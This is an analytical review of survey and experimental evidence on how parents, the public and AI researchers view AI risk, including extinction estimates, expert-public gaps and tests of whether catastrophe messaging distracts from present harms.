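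The results for sex are more consistent. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that American women were more supportive than men of a pause and of federal regulation. In the King's College London survey, 18 percent of women and 30 percent of men agreed that AI was positive for humanity. This difference between the sexes has little effect when a pollster compares all parents with all other adults, because both groups contain plenty of men and women. If 55 percent of the parents and 50 percent of the others were women, the 12-point difference would move the parents' result by only 0.6 points. But mothers may well be more cautious than the public as a whole simply because they're women, so the right comparison is with women of the same age who have no children.

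The decision to have children also complicates comparisons between parents and non-parents. *A scoping review of the green parenthood effect*, which covers research on parents and the environment, notes that people who choose to have children already differ from those who don't. Fear of AI could even affect that choice. A couple who expect a catastrophe within ten years may decide against having a baby, which would leave calmer people among the parents. Non-parents include people who will have children later, people who wanted children but couldn't have them, and people who never wanted any. *Prevalence and characteristics of childfree adults in Michigan (USA)* cites research in which people who planned to have children held more liberal views on federal spending and women's rights than the other two groups.

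Demographic traits may not explain much about who worries about AI. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. describes a Clearer Thinking study in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible harms from AI in October 2025. Superintelligence came 13th, though most of the lower-ranked items had similar scores. Twelve traits, including age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, together explained 8 percent of the variation in people's average concern. Women and people who considered themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned.

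The study doesn't test Sherman's claim directly, because parenthood was not one of the 12 traits. Groups can also differ in their opinions even when group membership explains little of the variance. If 60 percent of parents and 50 percent of other adults feared extinction, and parents made up 30 percent of the population, parenthood would explain less than 1 percent of the variance, but the 10-point gap could still decide a close vote. The study does make it unlikely that you could predict much about a person's fears from their demographic group, including whether they are a parent.

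### Following people as they become parents

Nobody seems to have asked the same people about AI before and after they had children, but researchers have done this with questions about the environment. The legacy hypothesis is their name for the idea that having children makes people care more about the world they leave behind. Campaigners make a very similar claim about parents and AI.

*The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* (Thomas, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) uses a British household survey to compare 18,176 adults' answers in 2009–2010 with their answers about three years later. In between, 1,656 of them had a child, including 740 who became parents for the first time. The survey covered three attitudes to living a green lifestyle and 11 habits, such as taking fewer flights. New parents were 29 on average and everyone else 48, so the researchers adjusted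 for age as well as income.

Very little changed, and most of the changes were the opposite of what the legacy hypothesis predicts. People with a new baby became slightly less likely to put on more clothes instead of turning up the heating, to use public transport or to share a car. The only reliable increase was in how much first-time parents who had already cared about the environment more than average wanted to live sustainably. That desire grew a little, but their habits didn't change to match.

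Caring for a baby can mean heating the house more and taking the bus less, so new parents' habits may be a poor guide to what they fear. Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, measured beliefs more directly, using seven rounds of a survey of 23,027 New Zealanders during which 1,522 births occurred. Neither mothers nor fathers became more convinced that climate change was real or that humans caused it, or more willing to accept a lower standard of living to protect the environment. First-time parents may have become slightly more convinced that it was real, but the result disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. They caution that about 400 first births may be too few to reveal a modest effect, and that a change might take longer than six years to appear.

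*A Comprehensive Test of the Green Parenthood Effect* reports five further studies with 49,164 people in total. Parents cared more about their legacy than others did, and reminding them that they were parents increased that concern but had no effect on their environmental views.

Thomas and colleagues also describe earlier research that may explain reactions like Kinder's. In one experiment, people judged the risk from asbestos more negatively when the researcher asked them to imagine themselves as parents, but having children at home seemed to make no difference. In another study, parents worried more about climate change than other people but didn't think the risk was any greater. Asking mothers to speak as mothers, as Sherman did, may bring out a fear that their everyday opinions don't reflect.

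This evidence counts against the assumption that having a child naturally makes people more concerned about dangers to the future. It can't settle the question for AI, because the dangers differ. Most parents in these studies could expect climate change to harm their children gradually, over decades. Sherman warns of a catastrophe within two to five years that would kill the children, and parents might respond to that differently. Telling a pollster that AI should slow down is also much easier for a tired parent than giving up the car. The climate studies therefore make a large effect of parenthood less likely, but parenthood could still have a smaller effect, or one limited to immediate threats.

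### A study that could settle it

The quickest improvement would be for pollsters to publish any data on parents they already have. If Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters recorded parenthood, and 30 percent of them were parents, a gap of about 5 points between parents and other voters could be distinguished from chance. A poll designed to detect a true 5-point gap four times out of five would need roughly 6,300 people. It should separate parents of young children from parents of grown ones, and compare each group with people of the same age, sex and education who have no children.

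A survey comparing parents with non-parents would show whether their views on AI risk differ, but not whether having children caused the difference. To find that out, researchers would have to add questions about AI to a long-running survey that follows randomly chosen people. They would then have to compare how views change among people who have a first child and similar people who don't over the same period, to allow for the effect of news about AI.

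Such a study would need about 800 first-time parents to detect a shift equivalent to 5 points on an evenly split question, if people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.5. The British survey recorded 740 in about three years, so a survey of that size could reach 800 in slightly longer and would need only a few extra questions. It would have to follow the parents until their children were at school, because they have little time to think about other issues in the first years.

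The survey questions should separately cover how likely people think extinction is, how much they worry about it, and whether they want AI development to slow down. If only worry rose after people had a child, parents would feel the danger more strongly without thinking it more likely. If their estimates and their support for a slowdown also rose, Sherman would have evidence that parents have a distinct view of AI risk.

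## Surveys that compare the public with AI experts

Experts who study and build AI expect far more good from it than the American public does. Their views on regulation are closer, and the surveys can't show which group is more worried about extinction.

### Benefits, jobs and control

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts, surveyed by the Pew Research Center in 2024. The adults were a probability sample. To find experts, Pew listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, wrote to those living in the United States and kept the ones who confirmed that they worked on AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so the experts include people who have never built an AI system. Pew could not weight the experts'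 answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so those answers represent only the experts who replied.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
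| Very concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| The government is more likely to regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Sixty-two percent of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public, so the experts were not more optimistic about everything. On this question, the Minnesota driver who pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate is closer to the experts than to most of the public.

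The public and the experts also agree less about control than they appear to. A quarter of the public was unsure how much control it wanted, while almost all the experts had an opinion. Among those with an opinion, about 74 percent of the public and 60 percent of the experts wanted more control.

Part of the gap between the experts and the public comes from the experts being mostly men. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the country. The experts' overall figure of 56 percent implies that only about a quarter of them were women. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent, still nearly three times the public's. Experts' views also differed by employer. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies.

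### How each group weighs risk

A German study helps explain why experts value AI more highly than the public does. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat." Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall, following an approach that Slovic helped develop for nuclear power and other hazards. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

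The experts also gave risk less weight in their overall judgment. Suppose two people agree that a use of AI scores 6 for benefit and 5 for risk. If one subtracts all of the risk and the other subtracts half, their overall scores are 1 and 3.5. Teaching the first person more about AI would not bring their overall scores closer, because they already agree on the benefit and the risk.

Results for single scenarios are less reliable than this general pattern. Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so each scenario has about 25 expert ratings. The public and the experts seemed to agree about AI making medical diagnoses and disagree about AI deciding legal cases, but 25 ratings are too few to tell how much they differed.

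In some fields, experts see about as much risk as the public does, or more. Brauner and colleagues cite studies in which health experts took smoking and obesity more seriously than the public did, and others in which experts and the public largely agreed about hurricanes.

### Agreement on regulation has limits

Pew asked a vague question, whether the government would do too little or too much. Experts are more reluctant when asked about a specific step. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked about AI systems that could perceive or feel things from their own point of view. Sixty-six percent of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while 41 percent of the researchers were in favor and 40 percent were against.

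The difference was even larger on whether developers should build these systems at all. Forty-one percent of the public agreed that they never should, compared with 17 percent of researchers. The median estimate in both groups was that such systems would have an even chance of existing by 2050. The public was more likely than researchers to think that AI with feelings would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them (59 percent against 46 percent).

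Conscious machines are an unusual subject, so opinions about them may not carry over to AI in general. Dreksler and colleagues also left out the policy and ethics conferences that Pew included, which probably made their expert sample less supportive of regulation. Even so, 70 percent of the public and 78 percent of the researchers rejected the idea of never having any rules.

### Forecasts of progress and harm

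In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of the forecasts. The experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent. These results suggest that the public's fear of AI does not come from overestimating what AI can do.

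The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts collected in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. A single plane crash caused by AI could meet that threshold, so these forecasts are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

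The institute also asked about a much larger disaster that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's surveys the best attempt its writers know of to forecast such events. The writers themselves thought AI would "probably not" kill everyone, but they found the odds worryingly high.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

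AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach who had published at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal.

Respondents to one question estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, which is closer to existential risk than to extinction alone. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When the organizers of that event, held at Harvard, asked their audience a similar question, the median was around 50 percent. The wording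 differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the main reason for the higher median is probably that people worried about AI are more likely to go to a talk about its dangers.

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10 percent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the same question was now 10 percent.

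This doubling exaggerates the change. People tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few change their minds. The mean rose by only 2 points, to 18.3 percent. Across all versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more, so the median only just reached 10. The response rate had also fallen from 15 percent, and a change in who replied could explain some of the rise.

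The researchers were split on which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years: 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. In the Associated Press poll of September 2026, only 8 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly. The questions and dates differ, but researchers and the public probably still want different speeds.

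Researchers may have changed their minds since 2024, given this year's incidents, but the evidence so far is thin. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews in which nearly 40 percent of 103 researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems. The margin of error for a sample that small is about 9 points, so the true figure could easily be the same 34 percent as before.

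### Why only 3 percent name extinction

A team at University College London got what looks like the opposite result when it asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam explains that she and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs.

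The narrow category leaves out some related worries. Another 4 percent wrote about alignment or losing control of AI, and smaller groups wrote about superintelligent systems, human disempowerment or safety in general. Together these make up at most 12 percent, and probably less, because one answer could count in several categories.

An engineer can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and still worry more about fake videos in this year's election. This engineer would answer University College London's open-ended question with fake videos and AI Impacts' prompted question with 10 percent, so neither survey would record both views.

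The best evidence that the two surveys are compatible comes from AI Impacts' own respondents. When asked about a list of things that could go wrong over the next thirty years, 83 percent said AI spreading false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The same respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent.

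Karanam is therefore right that researchers worry about many more immediate problems, and that headlines about doom give a poor picture of the profession. But her title goes too far in suggesting that they aren't concerned about extinction, since someone who names misinformation as their greatest worry may also be concerned about extinction.

### The critics and the reply

Some researchers think the AI Impacts surveys create the alarm they report. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined an invitation to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer," and that some required people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. He also doubts that respondents analyze the questions carefully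 before answering. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Other critics object to the choice of respondents. Margaret Mitchell of the company Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation and suspects that busy senior people generally do the same, which would skew the results towards junior people. Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruists.

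AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers most of the complaints about bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so worried people had no obvious reason to reply more often. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few left in protest at the questions on extinction. Women replied less often than men, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often. Their estimates of the risk were higher than average, so their lower response rate would have reduced the survey's overall estimate.

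AI Impacts' most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm, yet their median was also 5 percent.

That result refutes the claim that activists drove the median, but it supports Dietterich's other point. If researchers who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same estimate as everyone else, careful study can't have influenced the estimate much. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are not very reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from the 2023 survey, in which two descriptions of full automation produced median dates more than 69 years apart. It adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

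AI Impacts also admits that the word "extinction" can mislead when people quote its results, because some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to everyone dying. AI Impacts defends the surveys more modestly, as evidence against the old claim that nobody who works in AI was worried about it. The public would have had good reason to be reassured if that were true, but even rough guesses from thousands of researchers are enough to show that it isn't.

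### Comparing a share with a probability

In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters called extinction from AI likely. The median researcher gave it a 5 percent chance in 2023. A share of voters can't be compared directly with a probability, so these figures don't show that the public is five times as worried as researchers.

Imagine three groups of 100 people, in which anyone who puts the chance of extinction above 50 percent calls it likely.

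| Answers in the group | Share who call it likely | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 people say 1%, 28 say 5% and 27 say 60% | 27% | 5% | 18% |
| 73 people say 0% and 27 say 60% | 27% | 0% | 16% |
| All 100 people say 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

Both headlines would be true of the first group, because 27 percent of its members expect extinction and its typical member sees a 1 in 20 chance. If voters and researchers both resembled this group, they would have identical opinions. If voters resembled the second group and researchers the third, the typical voter would be less worried than the typical researcher, even though a far larger share of voters would call extinction likely.

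In the 2024 survey, 26 percent of the researchers put the chance of an outcome broader than extinction at 25 percent or more. If voters call anything above a 1 in 4 chance "likely," almost the same share of each group holds that view. If voters mean more likely than not, a smaller share of researchers than voters would agree.

Comparing medians also doesn't show whether the public or AI researchers give higher estimates. The American public's median was 15 percent in Rethink Priorities' survey and about 2 percent in one by the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers' median of 5 percent falls between them. A proper comparison would ask both groups about the same event and deadline, use the same answer scale, and report the full spread of answers.

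### What researchers say about involving the public

Few AI researchers bring up the public's lack of a say. In the University College London survey, about four people mentioned it, in 0.1 percent of the answers. One complained that companies deploy AI systems without asking the general public. About 200 people worried that the public misunderstands AI, for example by mistaking statistical methods for intelligence.

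As with extinction, not naming something as the greatest worry doesn't mean opposing it. Some researchers also raised related concerns, with around 4 percent objecting to a few companies controlling AI and 3 percent to companies developing it for profit.

Pew asked experts whose views AI designers take into account. Three-quarters thought designers consider men's views at least somewhat well, but only 44 percent said the same of women's. One Hispanic expert, whose department had no African American members, wanted to bring some in so that they would "have a seat at the table." That would make the profession more diverse without giving people outside it a say.

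The public is willing to defer to experts on technical questions. Both groups in the study by Dreksler and colleagues thought that technical AI researchers, brain scientists, psychologists and AI ethicists were the most important people to ask whether a machine has feelings. The two groups disagreed about whether anyone should build a machine with feelings, a policy question that technical knowledge alone can't answer.

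### Whose opinion is missing

The phrase "experts say" can refer to different groups of people. Among those who publish machine learning research, the typical estimate of the risk is 5 to 10 percent. But defining experts this way leaves out most specialists in AI ethics and, according to the 2024 survey, undercounts staff at the leading companies, which now publish less of their work.

People who work on AI safety tend to give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about half, without giving a date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also mentions Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly estimates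 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates can't be averaged because their deadlines and conditions differ.

These views don't represent the companies' staff either. Irving's view comes from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, the group that Ladish runs. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented. People who consider the danger negligible rarely spend their careers trying to reduce it, so a survey of safety researchers is almost certain to find alarm.

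Company executives know things about their unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but they have a financial interest in how people see those systems. They also expect faster progress than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that 25 leading researchers from companies and universities were divided about the risks of AI improving itself.

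None of these definitions covers all the knowledge the extinction argument requires. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a deadly virus is like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. Very few people in a survey of machine-learning researchers would be able to judge whether he is right.

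The choice of experts also affects what the public could add. Lawmakers who consult safety researchers at the leading companies will already hear warnings nearly as strong as Sherman's, so inviting parents would not be the only way to get extinction discussed. People like Pew's conference speakers are three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, so if lawmakers consult them instead, the public could add ordinary citizens' doubt that the benefits will reach them.

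## Experiments on what changes people's minds about AI risk

Reading about AI catastrophe makes people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause one, and it doesn't clearly reduce their worry about the harms AI already causes. These findings come from answers people gave soon after reading. Researchers know far less about whether the effect lasts, whether it leads anyone to act, or whether a parent would be a better messenger than a scientist.

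### The distraction objection

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

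The objection can be about individuals, who might read about extinction and stop worrying about biased hiring software. It can also be about institutions such as newsrooms, foundations and parliaments, which have limited time and money.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and finds most of them weak. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made more people worry about where AI was heading. Even if the warnings did attract money, it wouldn't follow that the money took attention away from present harms. The paper finds it more plausible that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current problems.

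### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the objection is true of individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose what each respondent reads and then compare the answers. Because the choice is random, the groups should be alike in every other way.

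The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, in samples balanced for gender and ideology.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*.

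Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first experiment, the researchers asked whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each one. They realized that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings.

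| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

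*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest don't change. This effect is modest, but the readers saw only five headlines.

If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the lower three rows would be negative. Only one is negative, the fall of 0.42 in May, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would appear true by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers applied a stricter standard.

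The June experiment did not replicate May's fall. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among the people it sampled. Unlike in June, half of May's participants were British, and each person rated only one present harm rather than all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. I think the paper's title is slightly too strong, because the experiments make a large distraction effect unlikely but can't exclude a slight one.

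Participants also thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes them as "much more worried about present risks." That difference comes entirely from likelihood, because participants rated existential and present harms about equally significant if they happened. This is surprising, since one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. The ten-point scale may be too short to show the difference, as someone who gives widespread job losses a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

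### Whether institutions get distracted

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Zurich experiments can't show whether talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in institutions, and lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

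People can rate every risk as serious on a rating scale without having to choose between them. A senator can rate both superintelligence and biased hiring software 8 out of 10, but if her committee has time for five hearings this year, each one on superintelligence leaves one fewer for everything else. Warnings about superintelligence could therefore distract her committee from present harms even if every member worried about both problems as much as before. Only one of Chuck Schumer's nine forums in 2023 was mainly about doomsday scenarios, which suggests that extinction did not take over that agenda. A proper test would count hearings, grants and news stories on present harms before and after the warnings of 2023 and 2026.

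Another limitation is that the control group read nothing. The February increase in AI's perceived capability to cause present harms might therefore come from the extinction story itself or from reading any alarming news about AI.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's tests

The earliest tests of extinction messages were simpler. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch non-profit that had asked people to name likely causes of extinction, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading a news article or watching a video about AI and extinction. The Observatory reported that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent. Videos raised it by about 5 points more than articles did.

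In the second round, in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven media items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which drew Sherman to the subject, raised the average estimate the most, by 11 points. Clips from CNBC and CNN raised it by 9 points. Another *Time* article, by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by only about 4.

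The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people better. After reading *The Economist*, 52 percent of participants mentioned AI as a cause of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before, compared with around 30 percent for Fox News. But with 50 people per item, the margin of error on that gap is about 19 points, and the outlets ran different stories with different speakers. To learn whether trust matters, researchers would have to show participants the same article under different logos.

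The measure was also biased toward finding an effect. It counted everyone who ranked AI higher the second time but left out those who ranked it lower. If answers changed only at random, some people would still rank AI higher, and the intervention would appear to work. And people who have just read an article about AI causing extinction will think of AI when asked what could cause extinction, so their answers may show only that they remember the article.

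### A book talk at Harvard

The survey at Harvard in March 2026 used the same before-and-after design with a longer event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

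*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event that about 180 people attended, 89 of whom completed surveys both before and after it. These 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent, though 61 percent of them didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 percent to 70 percent, but that exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

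People who knew less about the subject moved further.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is plausible, since newcomers had more to learn from the talk. The bottom row is weak evidence, because only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers. The organizers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, by which time an hour with a specialist may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

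Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average increase would be about 4 points instead of 6. Soares also co-wrote the paper that reports his talk's effect, although the paper openly states its limits.

The audience had chosen to attend, and 93 percent of the matched respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The talk may have changed their views because they were open to its message. A random group of Americans might have changed their views more, since they would have heard less about the subject beforehand, or changed them less, since they would have been more skeptical.

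### Why a control group matters

Neither the Observatory nor the Harvard organizers had a control group. This is less of a problem in an hour-long survey than in a month-long one, because outside news is unlikely to affect the answers in that time. Something about the session almost certainly changed the answers, but it may not have been the argument. People who answer the same question twice can guess what the organizers hope to see, and some may give that answer out of politeness, even on an anonymous form.

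At Harvard, the control group could have been a second audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject. If that audience's estimates had risen by 2 points, only about 4 of the 6 points would be due to Soares and Kestin.

In 2024, polls by AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, showed how easily a test without a control can mislead. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the polls as "small and scrappy." Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments and then estimated it again. Ten argued for taking the risk seriously. The eleventh was a control, introduced in the same way, that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

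The real arguments had little effect in the main poll, where 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1 point. In an earlier and much smaller version that printed counterarguments below each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. A campaign message that works on its own may therefore fail in a public debate, where someone usually answers it.

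The Observatory's 7-point increase may be larger because a video or a full article is more vivid than a short written argument, and because the Observatory tested most of its material before extinction was widely in the news. The difference is still a reason to treat the larger figure cautiously. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 percent of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute article on superintelligence. That figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how people would have answered after an article on another subject.

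Specialists may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), each AI expert read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three passages, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned of danger from technology. The fourth, a *Wired* article on blocking malicious uses of AI, served as the comparison because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The passages had no clear effect, but only about 110 experts took part, fewer than 30 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

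### Extinction, or jobs and children

People may change their estimate of AI risk without being moved to write to a senator. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction fail to prompt that kind of action, and that campaigners should talk about jobs, relationships and children instead.

The authors are professional campaigners, including two from the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and one from Blue State, a campaign agency. They therefore have a stake in showing that public campaigns are worthwhile. They have no obvious motive to play down the risk of human extinction, because they accept that AI could cause it.

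Their main evidence is a message test of 1,063 Americans from online panels on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the messages most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score.

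Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test provides decent evidence about which messages Americans prefer, but much weaker evidence about what would mobilize them. It measured no actions, had no control group, and scored messages only relative to each other. The ranking could be the same whether every message would have led respondents to act or none would have.

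Averages can also obscure the views of the people who matter most to a movement. Suppose 95 of 100 people find the message about jobs most compelling but would never act on it, while the other five choose the message about extinction and would volunteer every weekend. The test would rank jobs first, and a campaign based on that ranking would lose all its volunteers. The researchers' focus groups suggest this could happen. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

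Three messages are also a very small sample for judging a theme. One message about mental health, in which a person's AI therapist made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Three different messages about extinction might likewise have scored better or worse.

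The team's larger survey supports part of their case. In June 2025, it polled about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents put AI low on a list of important problems, behind war, climate change and unemployment. But when asked about particular dangers, 57 percent were concerned about jobs and 60 percent about human relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves put concern about losing control of AI at around 60 percent in various polls. On those figures, people worry about losing control as much as they worry about the subjects the paper recommends.

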